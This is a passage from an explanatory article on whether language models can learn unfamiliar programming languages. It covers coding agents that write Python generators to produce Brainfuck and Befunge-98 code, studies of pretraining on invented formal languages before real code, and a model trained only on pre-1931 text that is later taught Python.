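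Sharma and Chopra say that only a controlled experiment could determine the cause of the low scores. It would train models on varying amounts of code in a small invented language while keeping the complexity of its syntax fixed. If scores rose from near zero to the level of Python as the amount of code grew, scarcity would be the cause, but if they levelled off far below Python, the cause would be the language itself. Running the experiment twice, with a plain language and an awkward one, would show how much each cause contributes. The team has not run it, and their follow-up study again leaves a purpose-built language to future work.

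### Six agents with an interpreter

That follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), changed the working conditions but not the models or languages. It tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through a language in one long session, with a reference card but no solved problems. It could run programs any number of times on its own inputs. It then had three chances to pass six hidden tests, and saw only the number passed. Files carried over between problems, so an agent could reuse its earlier tools.

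The table compares the results with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix 500 real bugs and other issues in Python projects. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
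| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The agents' scores are within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 88 points apart in the esoteric languages. Other mainstream tests separate the agents more, with a 44-point spread on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, but rank them differently than the esoteric languages do. Kimi K2.5 scores 84% on LiveCodeBench and Haiku 4.5 only 41%, yet Haiku did twice as well as Kimi in the esoteric languages. Skill with algorithms in a familiar language evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can adapt to a strange one. The researchers ran every session three times, and no score varied by more than two problems out of 80.

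GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 took part in both studies. With prompting alone, GPT-5.4's best scores were 0% in Whitespace, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 11.2% in Befunge-98 and 6.2% in Brainfuck. As an agent, it scored nearly 100% without training on more esoteric code, so scarce training data can't have been a hard limit on what it could do. Kimi gained far less, except in Whitespace.

Being able to run code was only part of the difference. During the revision rounds, the models in the first study saw their programs' output on every test, along with the right answers, which the agents never saw. The first version of that study also tested coding agents with interpreters, and OpenAI's Codex had the best result, 13.8% in Brainfuck. The June agents had unlimited test runs and a lasting workspace, and apparently made much better use of them. The two Shakespeare tests may not be fully comparable, because a sample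 solution in the first study contains the line "You are 72", which the second study's reference card lists as invalid.

GPT-5.4 left almost no room for later models to improve on this test. Sharma and Chopra planned to update EsoLang-Bench on 1 November 2026 with at least 40 unpublished problems, perhaps a new language, and new runs of every model. As of early December, they don't appear to have released any results, and there don't seem to be any public scores for newer models.

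### Python programs that write Brainfuck

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, and wrote very little of that code directly. Nothing in the prompt suggested this technique, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

The problem of adding two integers shows why it helps. The short Brainfuck program for 3 + 4 near the start works only for single digits with a single-digit sum, but the tests include −50 plus −25, and 999 plus 1. A Brainfuck cell holds only numbers from 0 to 255, so a correct program has to read each number one digit at a time, remember its sign, carry from one cell to the next and print the answer without leading zeros. Opus 4.6's first attempt was 1,884 bytes long and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

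The paper describes the failed attempt as handwritten. But in a transcript in the appendix, which ends with a working program of exactly the same size, Opus starts with a simpler generator that passes two of the six tests. It then improves on that result by building a better generator, which stores each number as a sign and a series of decimal digits.

The basic idea takes only a few lines of Python. This generator produces the core of the program for 3 + 4:

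```
code = []
position = 0

def go(cell):
    global position
    arrow = ">" if cell > position else "<"
    code.append(arrow * abs(cell - position))
    position = cell

def add(cell, amount):
    go(cell)
    code.append("+" * amount)

def move(source, target):
    go(source)
    code.append("[-")
    go(target)
    code.append("+")
    go(source)
    code.append("]")

add(0, 3)
add(1, 4)
move(1, 0)
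print("".join(code))
```

The output is `+++>++++[-<+>]`, which leaves 7 in the first cell. The function `go` tracks the pointer and writes the right number of arrows, so the other functions can refer to cells by number. The `move` function produces a loop that empties any cell into any other.

The agents' generators were larger versions of this. GPT-5.4's generator named cells and had functions for clearing, copying and comparing them. Once an agent had working functions for reading, adding and printing numbers, later problems became much easier. In one session, Opus found least common multiples by combining code it had already written for greatest common divisors and multiplication. Human programmers also use generators. *Writing a ray tracer in Brainfuck* (mTvare6, 2026) describes using one written in Python to produce a Brainfuck program that draws a three-dimensional scene.

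Sharma and colleagues banned generators to find out how much the agents relied on them. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also fell sharply in Befunge-98. These drops may overstate the agents' reliance on generators, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command-line access, which agents also use for things like testing. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved nearly six times as many problems in handwritten Brainfuck as it had with prompting alone.

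The agents needed to write the generators in a general-purpose language they already knew well, but Python, JavaScript and Rust all worked. When the researchers required JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

Sharma and colleagues report on the project page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare. The Whitespace result is odd because, according to the paper, ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the language's invisible code, and Opus built an 84-line generator before trying the first problem. If the agents really could write Whitespace by hand, the earlier score of zero probably came more from how that test collected answers than from a lack of training data.

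### What helped the weaker agents

The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't come up with the idea of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one that worked. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them two kinds of help. The first was written advice drawn from Opus's sessions, such as to "treat Python as a compiler, not a scratchpad", to store numbers as decimal digits, and to fix the generator instead of its output when a test failed. The second was the same advice plus working code, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

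| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, but with the code, Sonnet matched Opus's own score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. GPT-5.4 mini went from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them. Both models could evidently use a generator but not build a reliable one. Haiku couldn't use the code either.

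For Brainfuck, the code consisted of tools for building generators, including functions that assign cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers. For Befunge-98, it was only a simulator, a Python program that runs Befunge-98 code. That makes GPT-5.4 mini's improvement from 11 to 64 surprising, because the model already had unlimited use of an interpreter. Perhaps the model found a simulator in the workspace easier to use in its own scripts, to check many inputs at once or see where a program went wrong.

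Running code more often did not make up for lacking a workable method. The researchers also varied how many times an agent could run code on each problem, from three to unlimited. Opus did better with more runs in both languages, and Sonnet did better in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so its advantage did not come from writing more.

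### Translating in each direction

These agents knew Python and had to write Brainfuck. A model that had learned to program only in Brainfuck would need to translate in the opposite direction, which is much simpler. The table below is a complete translator from Brainfuck to C. It assumes that the C program begins by creating an array of 30,000 cells, all zero, and a pointer `p` to the first one.

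| Brainfuck | C | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `>` | `p++;` | Move to the next cell |
| `<` | `p--;` | Move to the previous cell |
| `+` | `(*p)++;` | Add one to the current cell |
| `-` | `(*p)--;` | Subtract one from the current cell |
| `.` | `putchar(*p);` | Output the cell as a character |
| `,` | `*p = getchar();` | Read a character into the cell |
| `[` | `while (*p) {` | Repeat until the current cell is zero |
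| `]` | `}` | End of the repeated part |

The loop `[<+>-]`, which adds the second cell to the first, becomes:

```
while (*p) { p--; (*p)++; p++; (*p)--; }
```

A program can translate Brainfuck into C by looking up one character at a time, without understanding what the code is for. The only real complication is the end of the input, where C's `getchar` returns −1 but EsoLang-Bench's version of Brainfuck requires 0, so an exact translator needs one extra check.

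Translating Brainfuck to C is easy because C has everything that Brainfuck has. A translator from C to Brainfuck has to use cells and loops to build the many features that Brainfuck lacks, including named variables, functions, multiplication and numbers above 255. The agents' generators did part of that work.

Even in the easy direction, the translated C keeps Brainfuck's structure, with no meaningful names or reusable functions. Like the original, it can't open a file or connect to a network. A developer could fix this by starting from a richer obscure language that has commands for files and networks, which would only make the translation table longer. But translating the model's output doesn't help the model read C that people have written.

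### The invariance theorem and the cost of learning

There is a mathematical result that seems to show that the choice of language hardly matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, counting any input that the program reads. This length depends on the programming language. But for any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every piece of data x:

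K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

Here K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A, and K_B(x) is the length in B. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. This is the invariance theorem. The proof uses an interpreter for B, written in A, which takes the shortest B program for x as input. Together they produce x in language A, and their total length is the length of the B program plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for every x, so its length is the constant.

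Suppose a Brainfuck interpreter in Python is 1,000 characters long. Then Opus's 24,500-character Brainfuck program for adding integers has a Python equivalent of at most 25,500 characters. The theorem sets only an upper limit, and Python can add integers in a single line.

In the other direction, the constant is the length of a Python interpreter written in Brainfuck, which would be enormous. For a task whose shortest Python program is 100 million characters long, a constant of a few million would hardly matter. For a 20-character program, the theorem guarantees only that a Brainfuck version of at most a few million characters exists, which doesn't help someone who has to write it. The exact form of the theorem also assumes that the interpreter can read the other program as input. A Brainfuck program with no input has to spell out its data in commands, so the extra length can grow in proportion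 to the data.

The theorem also doesn't account for running time. An interpreted program takes more steps than a direct one, and an agent's Brainfuck programs had to finish within 10 million steps. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the shortest program either, and no algorithm can do that for every x.

For language models, the theorem's most important omission is the difficulty of learning. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, described an idealised predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Describing the world in a different language would add only a limited amount to this predictor's total error, however much data it saw, and the limit would depend on c. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Real models learn by making small adjustments to their weights, and the theorem doesn't limit how many examples they need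 or guarantee that they will ever find a program that works.

The experiments with Brainfuck show how large this gap can be. EsoLang-Bench documents the whole language in roughly a hundred lines, which in the theorem's terms leaves very little to specify. With those lines in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved at most five of 80 problems, but it solved 79 once it could test its ideas and build up a library of working code. Haiku 4.5 started with such a library and solved seven. The constant depends only on the languages, so it is the same for both models.

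## Pretraining on invented formal languages before real code

Some researchers train new models on invented languages before real ones. They start from random weights and train the model briefly on strings that a simple program generates, such as nested brackets or sorted numbers. They then train it on ordinary text or code and compare it with a model that skipped the first stage. Most papers call this first stage pre-pretraining, and it usually makes up no more than a few per cent of the training run.

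Strings from an invented formal language contain no facts and no syntax from real programming languages. If a model pretrained on them then learns Python faster, the pretraining must have taught it a general skill at handling sequences, or simply given it a better starting point for training.

### What a string of brackets can teach

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, compared many kinds of generated string, including these:

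| Kind | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | Close the most recently opened bracket first | `([{}])` |
| Crossing brackets | Close every bracket, in any order | `([{])}` |
| Stack | Pile up numbers, remove the top one at each `P`, then list the rest from the top | `1 2 3 P` → `2 1` |
| Set | Remove repeats | `1 2 2` → `1 2` |
| Sort | Put in ascending order | `3 1 2` → `1 2 3` |
| Union | Merge two lists without repeats | `1 2` and `2 3` → `1 2 3` |

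With the nested brackets, a model that has read `([{}` can open a new bracket of any kind, but the only one it can close is the square bracket. To predict `]`, it has to look back past the finished pair `{}` and find the latest bracket that is still open. Predicting Python code such as `print(items[len(x)])` requires the same step, since the next bracket to close after `len(x)` is the square one.

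Looking back for a particular earlier item is useful for much more than matching brackets. In one test, a tiny two-layer model was given 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and had to output its value. Accuracy was 11% without a warm-up and 98% after a warm-up on nested brackets. But a warm-up can evidently also teach habits that interfere with other tasks. The bracket warm-up cut accuracy from 76% to 36% on adding numbers with their digits reversed, and a warm-up on stack strings cut accuracy from 83% to 21% on sorting.

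### How much real data a warm-up saves

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) sped up models' learning of English by first training them on a formal language of crossing brackets. They argued that a good language for this first stage needs nested dependencies like those of human language, but must be simple enough for a transformer to learn reliably. They did not report results on code.

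Jiang and colleagues trained on real code after the invented data, using CodeParrot, a collection of Python files with their comments. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. Lee and colleagues used a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible values per cell, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule. Every sequence had a new rule, so the model had to infer it from earlier grids to predict the next one.

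| Warm-up | Model size (parameters) | Invented tokens | Real tokens without a warm-up | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets (Hu) | 1 billion | 30 million | 1.6 billion, web text | 33% |
| Set, sort or union (Jiang) | 124 million | 2.1 million | 1 billion, Python | 33% |
| Union (Jiang) | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 10.5 billion, Python | 25% |
| Cellular automata (Lee) | 1.6 billion | 164 million | 13 billion, Python | up to 38% |

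The saving is how much less training data a warmed-up model needs to match the loss of a model with no warm-up. The last figure is converted from a reported speed-up of up to 1.6 times, which covers mathematics as well as code. Under Hernandez and colleagues' effective-data formula, Jiang and colleagues' smaller warm-up was equivalent to over 300 million tokens of real Python, about 150 times its own size. The larger one was equivalent to about 30 times its size.

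Pretraining longer on an invented language doesn't necessarily help more. Hu and colleagues found that, for a 160-million-parameter model, the benefit of pretraining on brackets peaked and then declined as the amount of pretraining increased. Jiang and colleagues saw no clear link between the amount of invented data and the improvement.

There is less evidence that the warm-up helps models write working programs. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Jiang and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model solved no problems in 80 attempts without a warm-up and a few with one. After fine-tuning on more Python, its next-token prediction accuracy was 62.1% with the warm-up and 60.5% without it. Lee and colleagues reported a 4.55% improvement on MBPP with 32 attempts per problem, but found no statistically significant gain on HumanEval.

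Better generators might increase the savings. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the strings, keeping versions that helped a small model learn real data. Warming up on the resulting strings cut later training steps by 9–33% compared with hand-designed warm-ups on four language and code datasets.

### Which part of the warm-up helps

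The order of the symbols matters. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each string, which destroys the rule, the gains on their small tests largely disappeared. Hu and colleagues generated imitation bracket strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples as real ones. These were less useful than real bracket strings, and random strings were worse than no warm-up.

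A warm-up might help merely by giving the weights a more convenient size. To test this, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the warmed-up weights within each layer, which keeps their values but loses their arrangement. Shuffling removed the benefit in every small test except sorting, where some of it remained.

What the model learned could be held in its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, or in its MLP layers, which process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues tried copying only one kind from the warmed-up model, with the other reset to random values, and also tried copying both. Copying the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments, copying the MLP layers worked best for English, and copying both worked best for Python with comments. Lee and colleagues likewise found that resetting attention did the most damage, and that keeping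 the other layers made little difference on CodeParrot.

A skill that helps with code could plausibly reside in attention, because programs constantly refer back to earlier names and brackets, and models use attention to find them. After training on cellular automata, Lee and colleagues' models had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current token as models with random weights. Models also develop such heads by training on ordinary text, however, so random weights are a weak baseline. Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that heads learned from a formal language stay useful. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on English, and then switched off the other half. The model did better than when they kept a random half.

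The best kind of invented data also depends on what the model trains on next. Lee and colleagues measured the complexity of their automata by how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the output. For code, the best automata produced output that shrank to 30–40% of its original size, a range that includes the 32% for CodeParrot, the code dataset. For web text, more complex automata worked better.

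### Do the savings survive a fairer comparison?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against warm-ups in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. When they repeated one of Lee and colleagues' English experiments with a 400-million-parameter model, the warm-up lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. In the original set-up, the embeddings that represent tokens started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. When they reduced this to 0.02, the model without a warm-up improved by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made any difference.

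Jiang and colleagues' weight-shuffling test shows that the warm-up put useful structure into the weights. This doesn't resolve the objection, because a model with better starting weights may learn the same structure from real data just as quickly.

Stern and colleagues also compared models with and without a warm-up using the same total compute. The warm-up never beat training on text alone, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the model had to train on them repeatedly. When the warm-up was added on top of the normal compute, it still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

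Stern and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Lee and colleagues' claim that a warm-up on 164 million tokens of automata beats one on 1.6 billion tokens of English. Earlier studies restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that this restart worsens the final result when both stages are English, so the comparison probably favoured the automata.

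They also tried real code as a warm-up before web text. The model's loss on code began to rise as soon as training switched to web text. In related runs, models that started with code were, within the margin of error, no better at predicting GitHub code by the end of training than models that hadn't. Mixing the same amount of code evenly through training prevented the forgetting. A short early stage of training on any programming language may therefore have little lasting effect if the rest of the training is on prose.

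Stern and colleagues always used English as the main training data and didn't repeat the experiments in which real code followed the warm-up, so their results don't directly overturn the savings on Python. Until someone repeats those experiments with better starting weights, the savings of 25–38% are best read as upper estimates.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models. They warmed up models of up to 7 billion parameters on crossing brackets. One 3-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3 on ten general tests after 63 billion tokens, while the same model without a warm-up averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The average gain shrank from 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7 billion. But they didn't vary the starting weights either, and they ran most configurations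 only once. Single runs may mislead, because Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, found that the gains from brackets depend heavily on the set-up and on chance differences between runs. Small models still improved fairly consistently with one of their two tokenisers.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also disagree with Hu and colleagues about what the brackets teach. Yamaguchi's models got better at finding and copying something from much earlier in a text, but not consistently better at grammar. Cellular automata, which aren't nested like grammar, helped about as much as brackets. Set strings, which train a model to remove repeats, lowered the average score by 7.2 points, possibly because the model can do this by tracking which items it has seen, without finding where they appeared.

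This last result is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that Set strings were among the best for both English and code. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens of Set, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' warm-up appears to have been about a billion tokens. Jiang and colleagues also found that models transferred less well if they learned the Set task too thoroughly.

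When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed all web text and trained only on code and mathematics, the average gain from the brackets fell to 0.2 points. The ten tests covered skills such as reading comprehension and common sense but not programming, so this result doesn't show whether the brackets help a model learn to code.

A warm-up on synthetic data may help more when the real data is poor. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the training text for a 1-billion-parameter model. A warm-up on 65 million synthetic tokens reduced the amount of that text the model needed by up to 49%.

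### Training on invented data alone

All of these models were later trained on a lot of real text or code. Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) left that stage out. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, trained a model on the output, and tested how well it predicted several simple datasets it hadn't been trained on. Its predictions improved even though none of its training data was real.

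Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, extended the idea with two models that start from random weights. One writes programs in a language much like Brainfuck, with ten extra shortcut commands. A computer runs the programs, and the other model, the learner, practises predicting their output. One of the programs was:

```
+[.++]
```

The program sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly outputs the cell's value and adds 2 to it, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The learner receives only those numbers, not the program.

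The researchers rewarded the program writer for programs whose output would push the learner's weights in the direction the weights had recently been moving, which suggests that the output builds on something the learner can learn. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random noise is hard to predict and a learner can learn nothing from it. Within 512 rounds, the writer had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for powers of 3, neither of which turned up in a search through 164 million random programs.

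The learner's loss on real English, code, images and music fell steadily as training went on, following a curve of this form:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, A and α are constants fitted to each dataset, and E is the level the loss would never fall below. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as copying and repetition, from information specific to the world the data came from. A model can learn only the general patterns from invented data, so E stays higher than it would with real data. For Python, the missing information would include the keyword `def` and the names of library functions. Part of the improvement on code probably comes from the fact that code is repetitive, since a model that is good at copying can predict that a name will appear again.

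The learner could also pick up simple rules from examples in its prompt. With about eight examples, it began to add two numbers correctly, without having been trained on addition as a task. If a much larger model kept this ability, it might learn a new notation quickly from a manual. But these models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the experiments measured how well they predicted code, not whether they could write it. A simpler method that generated strings from random grammars did better on code and English than the Brainfuck-like programs did.

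### Models raised on toy programming languages

Training on brackets and automata can't show whether a model understands what code does, because neither is a program. An earlier paper, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (ICML 2023), trained a model from scratch on programs in a small language, each preceded by examples of its inputs and outputs. Another version of the study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), cites Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid.

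The model was trained only to predict the next token. Even so, a probe, a very simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, could predict the program's current and future states as the model wrote it. The more accurate the probe was, the more often the model wrote correct programs.

A probe might learn the rules of the language by itself instead of reading them from the model. To test this, the researchers kept the language's words and syntax but changed what the commands meant. If the probe were learning the rules by itself, it should learn the altered meanings as easily as the real ones. It did not, so they concluded that the model had learned to represent what its programs did after training on only one tiny language.

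In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented MicroPy, a simplified but Turing-complete language, and trained a small model to predict each step of running a program. The training programs were random and did nothing useful, but the model then correctly ran programs that people had written, including ones for binary multiplication and for solving logic puzzles. It could follow algorithms it had never seen, as long as they were written in MicroPy.

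Both experiments show that code in an invented language can teach a model execution rules, but neither tested whether that knowledge transfers to a second language such as Python. The warm-up studies did test transfer to real code, but with short strings that no one would use to solve a problem.

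## A model trained on text from before 1931 learns Python

Few experiments try to teach a mainstream programming language to a model trained on no code. The language model talkie, from April 2026, makes this possible because its training data contains almost nothing written after 1930. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call it a vintage language model, a term they take from the researcher Owain Evans. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

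talkie's training text predates digital computers and Alan Turing's 1936 description of his universal machine. At most, it could include descriptions of mechanical designs such as Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. The evidence in this section therefore concerns transfer to Python from old English prose that contains no programming languages, rather than from obscure code.

Levine and colleagues also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computing, on FineWeb, a large collection of present-day web pages. This modern model did better on general tests, especially those of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

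### Python from examples in the prompt

Levine and colleagues used the 164 Python problems of HumanEval to test whether a vintage model could learn to program. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, followed by the start of a new function and a description of what it should do. The prompt was a vintage model's only source of information about Python. The researchers scored each model by the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

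The researchers ran the test on a series of vintage models and their twins, trained with between about 10^19 and 10^22 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which for the full-sized talkie gives:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22

The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with more compute, but stayed far behind their web-trained twins. Levine and colleagues published the scores only as a chart whose scale ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Codex solved 70.2%, so the web-trained models are also weak at programming.

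All of the vintage models' correct answers were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. The core of each function is one expression:

```
(ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26    # encode, from the prompt
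(ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26    # decode, from talkie
```

`ord` gives a letter's code number, and subtracting the code for "a" turns the alphabet into the numbers 0 to 25. The `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so letters near the end wrap round to the beginning. For example, "z" is 25. Adding 5 gives 30, which leaves a remainder of 4, or "e". To decode "e", talkie's version subtracts 5 from 4 and gets −1. In Python, `-1 % 26` is 25, which is "z" again.

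Levine and colleagues think this answer suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. It might, since people wrote about ciphers long before 1931 and the words "encoded" and "decoded" appear in the problem. But the answer differs from the example by a single character, and a model that copied the line 100 times with occasional mistakes could also have produced it. The researchers don't report how many attempts were correct, a figure that would help to distinguish these explanations. The answer also happens to work because of how Python handles remainders of negative numbers. In C or Java, the remainder of −1 would be −1, and the same edit would decode "e" incorrectly.

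Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, compares talkie with a clever person from the 1930s, who could learn Python without difficulty. Sloan concludes that talkie can't really do so, though the tests are far from thorough. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person would have a textbook and a computer to practise on, whereas talkie had a few examples and no way to check whether its programs worked. Access to an interpreter helped GPT-5.4 enormously in Brainfuck, although GPT-5.4 already knew how to program.

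Poor text quality may also have held the vintage models back. Everything from before 1931 had to be transcribed from paper, and the usual scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. However, poor scans should also have hurt language understanding and arithmetic, where talkie came close to its twin. The much larger gap in Python more likely comes from the twin's training data, which included code and a great deal of prose about computers.

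### Traces of later text

talkie has read some modern text by accident. A document can slip in if its recorded date is wrong, or if an old book has a recent introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the collection with a classifier that looks for words and phrases out of place in their supposed period, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could still list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

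Talkie could know about the United Nations without having read any Python. But even a tiny leak into its 260 billion tokens of training data could include enough code to matter. The 13.7 million tokens that taught a Python-fluent model to write MoonBit would be only about one in 19,000 of talkie's training tokens. Talkie's programs are simple, which suggests that it hasn't read much code, though it may have read a little. When talkie came out, Willison (2026) noted that Levine had promised to publish more about the collection and to share it, or at least the scripts to rebuild it. Other researchers could then search it for code directly.

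### One hundred thousand repair sessions

In May 2026, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, who publishes models as ricdomolm, released two coding agents. *talkie-1930-coder* is fine-tuned from the vintage model and *talkie-web-coder* from its twin. Both were trained in the same way on 100,000 records of an agent trying to fix software. Dominguez-Olmedo started from the base versions, which avoids one source of modern influence, because Levine and colleagues had used two Claude models to train talkie's chat version.

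The bugs come from *SWE-smith* (2025), a method for producing repair tasks in bulk. It takes a working Python project, introduces a fault that makes some tests fail, and has a language model write a realistic bug report. The dataset has 50,000 tasks from 128 real projects. To turn tasks into training records, researchers run a capable agent on them and save everything it does. Dominguez-Olmedo did this in an earlier project, *mini-coder* (2025), with Qwen 3 Coder 30B, a programming model. The records for talkie were probably made in a similar way, although the model cards don't identify the agent's model.

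The agent program, mini-swe-agent, gives a model access to a command line and nothing else. Its instructions, which also appear in *SWE-ZERO-Free, 12M agentic coding trajectories made without an LLM*, require every reply to contain a thought and exactly one command. The program runs the command and returns the output, and this continues until the agent submits its work. An invented example shows how much different material a short record can contain:

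| Part of the record | Example | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | `mean([])` crashes when it should return 0 | How people describe faults |
| Thought | First find where the function is defined | Breaking a job into steps |
| Search command | `grep -rn "def mean" .` | Command-line tools |
| Output | `./stats.py:12:def mean(xs):` | How Python projects are organised |
| Edit | Change line 13 to `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | Writing Python |
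| Check | Run `mean([])` again and see that it gives 0 | Testing a repair before submitting it |

A model with no prior exposure to computers would therefore learn Python, the tools and the working habits all at once. However, Dominguez-Olmedo trained the models to predict only the agent's messages in each record, meaning its thoughts and commands. The bug reports, source files and error messages served only as context.

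The fine-tuning data was also large. *SWE ZERO 12M trajectories* puts the records from the mini-coder project at about 13,000 tokens each. At that length, 100,000 records would come to 1.3 billion tokens, which is only 0.5% of talkie's pretraining data but nearly a hundred times the MoonBit collection. The term "fine-tuning" understates this training, which taught the vintage model much of the programming that its pretraining had left out.

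### About twenty bugs out of 446

Dominguez-Olmedo tested both agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 issues come from only 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Evaluators often leave out issues that don't run properly on their systems. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, and Dominguez-Olmedo used 446.

| Model | Issues fixed in each run, out of 446 | Average (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
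|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-coder | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48 | 0.69 |
| talkie-web-coder | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75 | 1.04 |

The twin's lead of 1.27 points is fewer than six issues per run, and most of it comes from the single run with 31. Its other two runs only equalled the vintage model's best. The standard deviations describe how much individual runs vary, so they overstate the uncertainty in the averages. Even so, under Welch's t-test, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the two models were equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 0.8 points for the vintage model to one of 3.4 points for the twin. At the upper end, the twin would fix about three-quarters more issues than the vintage model.

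That calculation covers only the randomness in rerunning the same two models. Dominguez-Olmedo appears to have trained each model once, and another training run might have changed which one scored higher. The choice of issues also affects the scores. If the true success rate were 5%, a new sample of 446 issues would typically shift a score by about one percentage point either way.

The vintage model may have needed far fewer records to fix its first bug. PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code*, an automated summary of a story in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the model fixed a bug in the Python library xarray after fine-tuning on 250 samples. The summary doesn't include the number of attempts or the difficulty of the bug, so this is at most a sign that the ability starts to appear early in fine-tuning.

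### How much the missing code mattered

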